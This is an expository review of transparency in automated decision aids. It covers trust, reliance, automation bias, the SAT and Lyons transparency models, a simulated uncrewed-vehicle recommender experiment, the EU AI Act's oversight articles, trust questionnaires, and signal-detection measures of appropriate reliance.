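# Transparency in automated decision-support systems: effects on trust, situation awareness and team performance

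## What transparency, trust and reliance mean

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is an automated system that recommends a decision, which a person then accepts or rejects. Such systems are common in defence, aviation, healthcare, manufacturing and cybersecurity. None of them is right every time, so the person has to judge when to follow the advice. Transparency is how far the system lets that person see its goals, reasoning, limits and expected results. Designers hope this will help people judge the advice better.

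In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 simulated missions each, in which they chose one of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. The operator compares the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily a third party could spot them, and percentage weights show how much each measure counts. The choice is easy when the weights are 80, 10 and 10, but weights of 45, 45 and 10 require the operator to compare the vehicles on two measures at once. Rain and other conditions along a route raise or lower a vehicle's figures on these measures. A program called the Recommender uses the same information to recommend one vehicle as Plan A, and the other becomes Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to choose.

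The Recommender's reliability, the share of its recommendations that are correct, is 75%, so an operator who always picks Plan A will get three missions in four right. To do better, the operator has to spot some of the bad recommendations without rejecting too many good ones. The Recommender's errors come from missing a relevant condition, miscalculating a condition's effect, or both.

### Four kinds of automated work

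In 2000 the researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages, modelled on the stages in which people process information. In the vehicle task they would look like this:

- gathering information, such as the position of each vehicle and the weather on its route
- analysing it, for instance by working out how much fuel the rain will cost
- choosing the better vehicle
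- acting, which here means sending it.

A machine can do any of these stages partly or completely. Decision support belongs mainly to the choosing stage. The Recommender also does the analysis behind its choice, but the operator makes the final decision and gives the order.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, built three aids, each automating one more stage of the work than the last. Participants looked after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and dealt with its faults. The first aid only diagnosed the fault. The second also listed the repairs to make, and the third also carried them out once the operator had confirmed the plan.

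An aid that goes further along these stages can do more harm when it is wrong. Manzey and his co-authors describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested two aids for pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. When the aid was right, pilots made more correct decisions with either aid than without one. When it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice, and the loss was larger with the aid that recommended a response. By contrast, participants in a study by Lorenz and colleagues spent more time cross-checking an aid that would act by itself unless they vetoed it than one that only recommended actions. However, the two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes that result hard to interpret.

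### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust is needed only under these conditions, so an operator who could check every calculation instantly would not need to trust the Recommender.

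Reliance is whether the user follows the advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using an older psychological model by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, the operator may believe that the Recommender usually gets the weather right. That belief contributes to trust, trust leads to an intention to accept Plan A, and the operator clicks on it. But people sometimes trust a system and still don't use it, because they have no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves. Their workload and their confidence in their own ability also affect what they do. An observer therefore cannot be sure from the clicks alone how much the operator trusted the system.

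Some researchers define trust as an intention instead. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* identifies this definition and Lee and See's as the two most cited in research on trust in AI, and connects them in a simple model in which people form an intention by weighing their attitude towards the system against the risk they perceive. In this model, an operator whose opinion of the Recommender stays the same all day could follow it on a mission that risks some equipment but hesitate on one that risks lives.

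### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

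The usual names for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor a system badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse largely on false alarms, which often arise because designers forget how rare the condition is that the alarm should detect. Suppose that a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and that an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the normal hours. There will be about ten false alarms for each real one. Operators then have a reason to start ignoring the alarm, and if they do, they will sooner or later ignore a real fault.

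Tatasciore and colleagues use these terms in a narrower sense for decision aids. Misuse is accepting incorrect advice, and disuse is rejecting correct advice. Choosing Plan A when the Recommender is wrong is misuse, and choosing Plan B when it is right is disuse. An operator who simply becomes warier will commit less misuse but more disuse. Reducing both at once requires some ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

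Automation bias is one cause of misuse. Mosier and Skitka introduced the term in 1996 for using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People then rely on the advice instead of checking the information themselves. Following a wrong recommendation as a result is called a commission error.

Manzey and colleagues describe several ways commission errors can happen. Some people see information that contradicts the aid but believe the aid anyway, and others never look. In two earlier studies with a life-support simulation, participants could check the aid's diagnosis against other readings before accepting it. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of the participants in one study and 75% in the other accepted it. Most of them had not checked properly, and few of those who had checked everything made the mistake. The tendency was stronger among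 people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training. Manzey and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people may also look at the contradicting information without taking it in.

The distinction between misuse, which is an outcome, and automation bias, which is a way of deciding, matters for design. Even an operator who checks carefully will sometimes accept bad advice, and that counts as misuse. Automation bias does no visible damage as long as the advice is right.

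### Situation awareness

To check a recommendation, the operator needs situation awareness, or knowledge of what is going on. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises its three levels as perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, an operator perceives the rain symbol on the first vehicle's route, comprehends that the rain will slow this vehicle but not the other, and projects that the second vehicle will get there sooner.

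Automation can weaken situation awareness, because people who no longer gather and analyse the information themselves may lose track of it. They also need to know about the aid itself, and knowing the situation does not guarantee this. For example, an operator may understand the weather but not know whether the Recommender's advice accounts for it.

### Transparency

Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), describe a long-held principle of human factors research that users should be able to observe directly in the interface what the automation is responsible for, what it can do, what its goals are, what it is doing and what effects it has. Earlier writers used the terms visibility or observability. In *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), Christoffersen and Woods used observability to mean the user's ability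 to see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next. They paired it with directability, the user's ability to redirect the agents when something needs to change.

Some definitions of transparency describe the interface, as Skraaning and Jamieson's does, while others describe the user's awareness or understanding. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, writes that transparency refers to an operator's awareness of an agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The US National Academies define it as "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", which Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) quote in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. If transparency means understanding, experiments cannot test whether it produces understanding. It is more useful to define transparency as what the system lets the user see, and to test separately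 what the user understands from it.

Transparency also varies in degree and kind. Researchers often compare several defined levels of transparency, and many take these levels from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which builds partly on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

### From transparency to performance

The argument for transparency is that a user who sees the system's reasoning will understand it, and can therefore predict when the system will be wrong. The user will then trust the system accordingly and rely on it when it is right, so the two will perform better together.

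The Recommender shows how this should work. In the fuller of the two displays that the students used, bar graphs show the score that the program calculated for each vehicle, and symbols above each bar mark the conditions included in the calculation. Suppose that the map shows rain on the recommended vehicle's route, but there is no rain symbol above its bar. An attentive operator notices that the program has left out the rain, which makes the vehicle's score too good. The operator corrects the score and finds that the other vehicle is better. The operator then trusts this recommendation less, whatever they think of the Recommender in general, and picks Plan B, which sends the better vehicle.

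Each link can fail. A display can show more than people can take in, and Bhaskara, who reviewed five experiments, suggests that very detailed displays may overwhelm operators. To understand the reasoning, people need to know the task as well as see the reasoning. Someone who does not know that rain affects the vehicle cannot tell what the missing symbol means.

Predicting errors is harder than finding flaws in the reasoning, because flawed reasoning can still produce correct advice. The experimenters made the Recommender miscalculate on 10% of the missions where its advice was correct. These mistakes were too small, or in the wrong direction, to change which vehicle was better, so an operator who rejected the advice because of them would have been wrong. Still, predictability does seem to matter a good deal to people. Lee and See review studies in which a small fault with unpredictable results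 hurt trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

Trust can also change without any gain in understanding. Lee and See cite research in which people trusted web pages more when they had cool colours and a balanced layout. In studies of aids for detecting targets, more realistic images led to more trust and reliance, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A rich display of reasoning might also increase trust by making the system look competent. The vehicle experiment does not rule this out, because with the fuller display the students reported more trust and accepted more of the correct recommendations, but did not reject more of the wrong ones.

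Users who trust a system the right amount may still not rely on it accordingly, for example because they lack time. Even when they do, the joint result of user and system improves only if they can replace bad advice with something better. When the choice is between two vehicles, rejecting a wrong recommendation leaves the right answer, but a doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis still has to find the correct one.

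### Why more trust is not the aim

Trust calibration is the match between a user's trust and a system's actual reliability. If a system is right 75% of the time, a user who trusts it completely will accept too many bad recommendations, and a user who thinks it is guessing will reject too many good ones. Lee and See call these overtrust and distrust, and their first recommendation to designers is to aim for "appropriate trust, not greater trust". Calibration has two parts: knowing overall that the Recommender is right about three times in four, and having more trust in the particular recommendations that deserve it. Overall calibration is not enough to catch a bad recommendation, because an operator who knows only the 75% figure has no reason to prefer Plan B on any particular mission.

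A review by Jonker, Tielman and colleagues found that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of appropriate trust in AI. The general idea is still enough to rule out a common way of judging a design, which is to ask whether it increases users' trust in the system. If users already overrate a system, a good display would lower their trust in it.

Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well and reliably, from trustable automation, which people understand well enough to trust to the right degree. High performance sometimes requires algorithms that are extremely hard to understand. They argue that a simpler, less capable system may therefore sometimes be better when the result depends on a person knowing when to step in.

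## Choosing what the system shows about itself

A designer who wants people to know when to step in has to decide what the system will show them. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compared four models that offer guidance on what information to disclose, how and when.

The largest of these choices is what to disclose. Bhaskara describes two models for this choice, one by Lyons and one by Chen and colleagues. Both are about robots and other agents (machines or programs that pursue goals with some independence), but their categories also fit a simple decision aid such as the Recommender.

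### Lyons's models

The older framework comes from Lyons's *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). Lyons thought that earlier experiments had each covered only part of the subject. Kim and Hinds had studied explanations of a robot's unexpected behaviour. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had told users how reliable an aid was, and Dzindolet and colleagues had told users why an aid might make mistakes.

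Lyons put these kinds of information into one framework and added others. Four models cover what users need to know about the robot and its view of the world:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and the broad rules it follows. For example, if a robot can override an order, its users should know this beforehand, and know when it would happen.
- The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its errors and what it can do in the present conditions. Suppose that a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. An operator who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it is flying back to base will suspect a fault.
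- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches its conclusions. If operators know that it combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors, they can take over when someone has tampered with the sensors.
- The environment model covers what the robot has detected about the terrain, the weather, possible hostility and time limits. For instance, a robot may climb to avoid an attack, and its sensors may work less well at that height.

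Lyons's other two models concern the robot's information about its users. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much the robot does by itself. Lyons suggests using Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages of automated work to divide the tasks. The human state model covers what the robot has detected about the user's workload, emotions and physical condition. Some cars already monitor drivers for fatigue, and if a car takes control because the driver is tired, the driver should be able to see that this is the reason.

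The Recommender needs only the simplest teamwork model, because the division of labour never changes. It has no information about the operator's state. The part of Lyons's framework that covers the operator's state would start to apply if the program adjusted its display to an estimate of the operator's trust.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published at the US Army Research Laboratory, presents the SAT model, which is built mainly from three older theories. The idea of three levels comes from Endsley's account of situation awareness. From Lee and See, the model takes the idea that trust in automation depends on its purpose, process and performance, or roughly what it is for, how it works and how well it does. Lee later proposed that displays should show all three, and their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm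 the operator. The third theory, Rao and Georgeff's Beliefs, Desires, Intentions framework, describes a software agent by the information it holds about the world, the goals it could pursue and the goals it has committed to.

The levels of the SAT model are:

- Level 1: the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2: the reasoning behind those actions, including constraints such as fuel or no-fly zones.
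- Level 3: the outcomes that the agent projects, how likely they are and how uncertain the projection is.

Unlike Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, the SAT levels describe what a display contains, so designers can use them as a checklist. For the Recommender, Level 1 would include the recommended vehicle, Level 2 the conditions behind the recommendation, and Level 3 the expected travel time and fuel use of each vehicle.

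The original SAT model has no equivalent of Lyons's two models about the human. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) expanded it to include teamwork and two-way communication. For example, an agent might plan a route around three constraints when the operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them no longer matters. If the display lists the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to ignore that one. Without the list, the operator might never realise that it had made the plan worse.

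### The vehicle task in full

The uncrewed-vehicle task from the University of Western Australia shows what these categories look like on a screen. Each mission has an aerial map of a rural, coastal or urban area, marked with the area to search and the routes of two vehicles, one blue and one purple, that travel by land, water or air. The screen gives numbers for three capabilities of each vehicle, which are time to destination, discoverability and fuel consumption. Lower numbers are better on all three. A separate window shows the percentage weights, which the experimenters set in advance for each mission.

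Four yellow symbols on the map mark environmental factors such as rain. Only factors on a vehicle's route count, and each mission has between one and three of these. Each symbol shows the type of factor, a letter for the capability it affects (T, D or F), and the direction and size of the effect. An alerts window lists the same factors and their effects. The operator can therefore work out the answer by hand, and the students did this on 20 practice missions before they used the Recommender.

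The low-transparency screen adds the recommendation and one clue to the reasoning behind it. In the table of capabilities, those with more weight have larger rows. Tatasciore and colleagues consider this roughly equivalent to SAT Level 1.

On the high-transparency screen, the table also labels the vehicles "better" or "poorer" on each capability, as rated by the program. Each capability has a bar graph in which a shorter bar is better. Each factor symbol above a bar comes with the number the program added or subtracted. A green border marks the bar of the vehicle rated better. The experimenters treat this screen as covering all three SAT levels because it shows both the calculation and the projected effect of the conditions on each plan.

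Suppose that travel time has 80% of the weight, and that the two vehicles start with times of 20 and 24. Rain on Vehicle 1's route adds 8 to its time, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice. The Recommender might count the rain correctly, miss it, or miscalculate its effect:

| | Rain counted correctly | Rain missed | Rain miscalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1's calculated time | 28 | 20 | 22 |
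| Vehicle 2's calculated time | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Plan A | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 1 |
| Above Vehicle 1's bar on the high screen | rain symbol, +8 | no symbol | rain symbol, +2 |

On the low-transparency screen, the operator sees only which vehicle is Plan A. Both errors look the same as good advice, and the operator can catch them only by adding 8 to 20 and comparing the result with 24. On the high-transparency screen, the operator can notice the missing symbol or see that the +2 does not match the effect in the alerts window.

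The high screen doesn't flag the error, though. In both cases the green border and the label "better" also go to the wrong vehicle, so an operator who looks only at them will see support for the bad advice. The operator also needs information that does not share the Recommender's mistake, which here comes from the map and the alerts window. If a faulty weather report had left the rain off the map as well, the map would agree with the Recommender and nothing would look wrong.

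The high-transparency screen also does some of the operator's arithmetic, which could help even someone who receives no recommendations. But in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), additional information improved performance only for people who received recommendations. This suggests that the extra information mainly helps people use the advice.

### In training or on the display

Lyons describes putting information in training or in the interface. Training suits the robot's purpose and its methods of analysis, which a user can learn once. A display is better for information that changes from case to case, such as the robot's progress or the weather. Designers often need both. Tatasciore and colleagues told students in training that the Recommender was only "reasonably reliable", and before each half of the experiment they explained the screen the students were about to use. Without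 that explanation, the students might not have known that a missing symbol meant a missing factor.

Training alone can also provide some of the explanation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) found that participants performed better on a simulated task of avoiding collisions at sea when they were told beforehand which attributes the aid used.

Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot for a short time, because people with a deep understanding of a system may rely on it quite differently. The same caution applies to the vehicle experiment, since the students' training consisted of short presentations and practice missions. Professional operators might benefit more from the high screen or need it less.

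### Text, graphics and conversation

The same information can be shown in different forms. Chen and colleagues recommend graphics over numbers for comparing how uncertain several options are, and describe ways to show an agent's reasoning graphically. In one of these, by Kilgore and Voshell, vehicles that can reach the target sooner have larger icons, and an icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle's equipment fits the task. An operator can then quickly see why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle. But graphics can become too dense. De Visser and colleagues put five levels of evidence about trust into a single icon, and Chen and colleagues point out that users would have to memorise many combinations, some of them nearly identical.

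A system can also present its reasons in different forms. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), 24 chemical engineering students used an aid that judges whether a part of a hydraulic system needs replacing. The aid presented its rationale as a graph of how much each measurement counted, as a set of decision rules, or as both. The experiment found no evidence that presenting a rationale improved the students' performance, reliance, trust or workload.

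Language models make another form possible, in which users ask the system questions. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, compared this with an ordinary dashboard. Their system monitors drone networks for attacks, and a person checks its alerts afterwards. Four kinds of explanation were available:

- how a measurement generally affects the probability of an attack
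- how much each measurement contributed to this verdict
- what would have to be different for the verdict to change
- what the system would predict if the user altered a value.

The dashboard had a separate module for each kind of explanation. In the conversational version, the user typed a question, and a language model chose a suitable kind, ran the analysis and summarised the result in prose. It also suggested questions to ask.

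Nguyen and colleagues divided 57 people with some experience of AI evenly between the dashboard, the conversation and a control group with no explanations. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, recording a decision before and after using the interface. The system was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. The experimenters also made sure that its stated confidence was no guide to whether it was right, so that participants had to examine the explanations. The results were:

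| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first judgement corrected when the system was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first judgement kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both interfaces improved accuracy, but a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%, so much of the improvement could have come from people agreeing more often rather than judging individual alerts better. The conversation group gave up most of their correct judgements when the system contradicted them. They rated their explanations as slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs (4.10 against 3.90), but the two groups' trust ratings were almost the same.

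Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent summaries are easier to accept and can hide uncertainty, whereas a dashboard keeps the raw data in view. This is plausible, but the evidence for a difference between the two interfaces is weaker than it looks in the table. The tests compared all three groups together, so they don't establish that the conversational interface was worse than the dashboard. There were also only 19 people in each group and six wrong verdicts. The evidence that both interfaces made people more likely to abandon correct judgements is stronger, because the difference from the control group is much larger.

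### Always or on request

In both of Nguyen and colleagues' interfaces, users had to ask for an explanation, either by opening a module or by typing a question. The Recommender's graphs stay on screen throughout the mission. Permanent information takes up space and attention on every decision, including easy ones. Information on request avoids this, but it helps only people who think of asking, and someone who already believes a wrong recommendation has little reason to ask. Suggested questions, like those in the conversational interface, may reduce this problem, but they also steer users towards the questions the designer thought of.

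The students learned after every mission whether the Recommender had been right, so they could get a fair idea of its reliability whichever screen they used. Outside the laboratory, an operator who sends one vehicle may never find out whether the other would have done better, and would therefore have more need for the display to show how reliable the system is.

### What "high transparency" means

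Two experiments can both compare low with high transparency and yet test different things. The table compares the vehicle experiment with four earlier ones that Bhaskara reviewed, using Bhaskara's labels for their levels:

| Experiment | The lowest level showed | "High" added |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues: plans for uncrewed vehicles | the plan | what the agent was uncertain about, such as the effect of fog on speed |
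| Stowers and colleagues: a similar planning task | the plan and the reasons for it | the predicted success of each plan |
| Selkowitz and colleagues: a robot that carries supplies | the robot's status, location and resources | the predicted use of resources |
| Wright and colleagues: routes for a convoy | a notice that the agent recommends a new route | the age of the report behind the recommendation |
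| Tatasciore and colleagues: choice between two vehicles | the importance of each capability | the program's calculations and projected scores |

Stowers and colleagues' lowest transparency level already included the system's reasons, which Mercado and colleagues added at their middle level. A benefit over "low" transparency therefore means different things in the two studies. In Wright and colleagues' study, the "high" level added only one ambiguous detail, and in one of their experiments participants did no better with it than with no reasons. This does not show that explaining calculations is useless.

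Definitions of transparency also differ. A nuclear power plant control room could follow the principle described in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* without explaining why the automation made any particular choice, and SAT Level 2 is mainly about such explanations.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues gave 34 ship navigators an anti-collision system with four levels of transparency that differed in both the amount and the type of information. If the navigators do better at one level, it is hard to tell whether the amount or the type was responsible.

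Rajabiyazdi, who called the field "a mess" in the same talk, tried to make such studies comparable for a statistical review of 46 experiments. The method sorts experiments by whether they add one, two, or more than two types of information to the comparison display. This controls for what was already on the screen. But it counts a reason for a decision and an indicator of the system's status as one type each, although they may have quite different effects.

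### Are the SAT levels a scale?

Chen and colleagues did not intend the SAT levels as a scale from less transparency to more, though they look like one because they are numbered and experiments usually add them cumulatively. They point out that situation awareness builds up through the levels in Endsley's model, but they call the SAT levels "simply different aspects" of transparency. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, which are Levels 1 and 3.

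Level 1 comes first in a limited sense, since a predicted arrival time means little to someone who does not know which vehicle the system wants to send. Levels 2 and 3 have no such order, since a display can give either reasons or predictions without the other.

Three kinds of information allow seven displays, not counting an empty one. An experiment that compares Level 1, Levels 1 and 2, and all three levels tests only three of them. If people do best with all three levels, the predictions may be useful without the reasons, or only together with them. Testing a display with just Levels 1 and 3 would help show which, but none of the experiments in the table above included one.

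The boundaries between the levels are also blurred. Chen and colleagues list the history of an agent's past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. Their model places uncertainty in Level 3, but Selkowitz and Stowers each gave it a separate level in their experiments. Selkowitz and colleagues' lowest level showed the strongest influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems closer to Level 2.

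Adding one SAT level to a display can also improve a different level of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues in which participants understood the reasons for a robot's actions better once the display also showed predicted outcomes, even though it had already shown the reasons. Perhaps the predictions made the reasons easier to interpret.

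It therefore makes more sense to treat the levels as three overlapping kinds of information than as points on a scale. Designers applying an experiment's results should look at what was on the screen, not just the level's number or label.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The law limits the designer's freedom for some systems. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override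 or stop the system.

Neither article prescribes a transparency level or a type of display. A provider could meet much of Article 13 through documents and training. Article 14 is harder to meet that way, because the person overseeing the system has to judge its output as it appears.

High-risk systems include AI for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a Recommender used only by an army.

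## Measuring trust and whether it matches reliability

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system should remain aware of automation bias. To find out whether a display helps with this, a provider must measure both what users think of the system and what they do with its advice. Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually ask people about it, but they can observe reliance because it is behaviour.

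### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which goes back to a report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is reliable". Researchers reverse the scores for the negative statements and average all 12.

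The scale's statements come from a statistical analysis of words that people connect with trust. Expert reviewers for a database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University call parts of that analysis non-standard and point out that the word groups behind the scale seem to match those for trust between people. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the original scale skews answers towards positive ratings. The skew should affect both displays in an experiment that compares two, so it is a smaller problem there than in a claim that users trust a system too much.

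*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested the scale more fully. In one study, 270 people in the US each read about an AI application, such as a self-driving car or a medical app, that performed either well or badly. In another, 270 people read about applications that treated their users more or less honestly. Trust scores were much higher for the better version of every application, and they were the strongest predictor of whether people said they would use it. But participants never used the applications, and asking them whether an imaginary app is reliable is close to asking whether they would follow its recommendations.

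Twelve questions are too many to ask during a task, so researchers usually ask them at the end. The same paper therefore offers a short version, in which people rate only their confidence in the system, its reliability and whether they can trust it. In two further studies, the short version performed about as well as the full scale.

Tatasciore and colleagues measured trust by having students rate six statements, adapted from a 2011 scale by Merritt, from 1 to 5 after each half of the vehicle experiment. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes another experiment with the same program and quotes one of the statements, "I trust the Recommender". Participants in that experiment also rated their confidence in their own decision after every mission, which is useful because self-confidence affects reliance too.

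The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit research organisation. It gives an understanding score based on four statements, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and a performance score based on five, such as "The system performs consistently". A designer could use the two scores to see whether a more detailed display makes people feel they understand the system better without making them think it works better. The understanding score measures only how well people believe they understand the system, so researchers have to ask questions with right answers to find out what people actually know.

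Researchers can choose from many other scales. Kohn and colleagues (2021) reviewed 30 of them in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, sometimes just one. This makes trust ratings from different experiments hard to compare.

### Standard scales at sea

Most of these scales have been tested on students or online volunteers. Jirak, van Rooy and Saroukanoff (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, tried some on people who work on ships. Participants looked at images of encounters with other vessels, first without help and then with advice from a simulated "maritime assistant". The researchers left "AI" out of its name because they feared a negative reaction. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers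 of the watch.

The researchers used the Jian scale without its statement about familiarity. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a scale's questions go together, was above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. Trust was almost the same after a simple encounter and after an ambiguous one in dense traffic. This could mean that the scale captures a general opinion of the assistant, which a single encounter does not change. But the assistant's advice was correct both times, so there may have been no reason for trust to change. The survey cannot show whether the ratings would have fallen after bad advice.

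The eight statements about the assistant's explanations, adapted from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues, worked less well. Alpha was only about 0.6, and the answers split into three separate factors in a statistical analysis. This is probably because the statements cover different things, including whether the output was hard to understand, whether the assistant was distracting, whether the participant would follow it, and whether the participant had changed their plan after seeing it. Averaging the answers into one score hides these differences.

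The researchers also reversed the score for "The outputs of the assistant are very predictable" because the answers tended to go in the opposite direction from those to the other questions. As a result, the assistant's explanation score was lower when a seafarer found it predictable. Anyone who adapts a scale to a new profession should check the answers to each question before adding them up.

### Observing reliance

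The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final decision matches the advice. If users also answer once before they see the advice, researchers can measure the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which users change their answer to match the advice.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) used both measures in an online experiment with 298 participants. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged from 15 students' records whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. Half of the participants saw this prediction immediately. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the prediction and could revise their answer. In each group, about half also saw an explanation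 highlighting the three most important facts in the record. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right.

Participants agreed with the system in 73% of cases. Those who gave their own answer first switched in 35% of the cases where the system contradicted them. People with high switch rates tended to have high agreement rates too (a correlation of 0.70), but two people with the same agreement rate can have very different switch rates. Suppose one participant's first answers match the system's on 12 of the 15 cases, and this person never switches. Another participant's first answers match on only six cases, but this person switches on six of the other nine. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but the first has a switch rate of 0% and the second 67%.

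Neither rate accounts for whether the advice was right. Measures of appropriate reliance do, by counting how often people accept correct advice (the hit rate) and reject wrong advice (the correct rejection rate). When people answer both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can measure this more exactly by counting how often the advice corrected a wrong first answer and how often people kept a right one. Nguyen and colleagues did this with their drone alerts.

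Asking for a first answer can also change what people do next. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, it raised the odds of accepting wrong advice by a factor of about 1.6. In an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, it reduced such overreliance, and veterinary radiologists in another study agreed with an AI system less often when they had to answer first. It is not clear why the results differ. For now, designers whose systems will show advice immediately should be careful with switch rates, because measuring them requires a first answer, which may itself change behaviour. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow in which people will use it.

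### Sensitivity and response bias

A hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice, so the false alarm rate is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. A user can raise the hit rate just by agreeing more often, but this will usually lower the correct rejection rate. Signal detection theory separates this general tendency to agree from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

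Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. A user who accepts good and bad advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the user is biased towards accepting advice.

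Suppose a system is right in 75 of 100 cases. User A accepts 60 of the 75 correct recommendations, a hit rate of 0.8, and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, a false alarm rate of 0.4. This gives a d′ of about 1.09 (0.84 + 0.25) and a c of about −0.29. User B accepts the same 10 wrong recommendations as A but 69 of the correct ones. User C accepts 60 of the correct recommendations, like A, but only one of the wrong ones.

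| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 | 60 of 75 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.66 | 2.59 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.58 | 0.45 |

A has some ability to spot bad advice but gets 75 cases right, the same number as someone who always agrees, because A catches 15 errors but also rejects 15 good recommendations.

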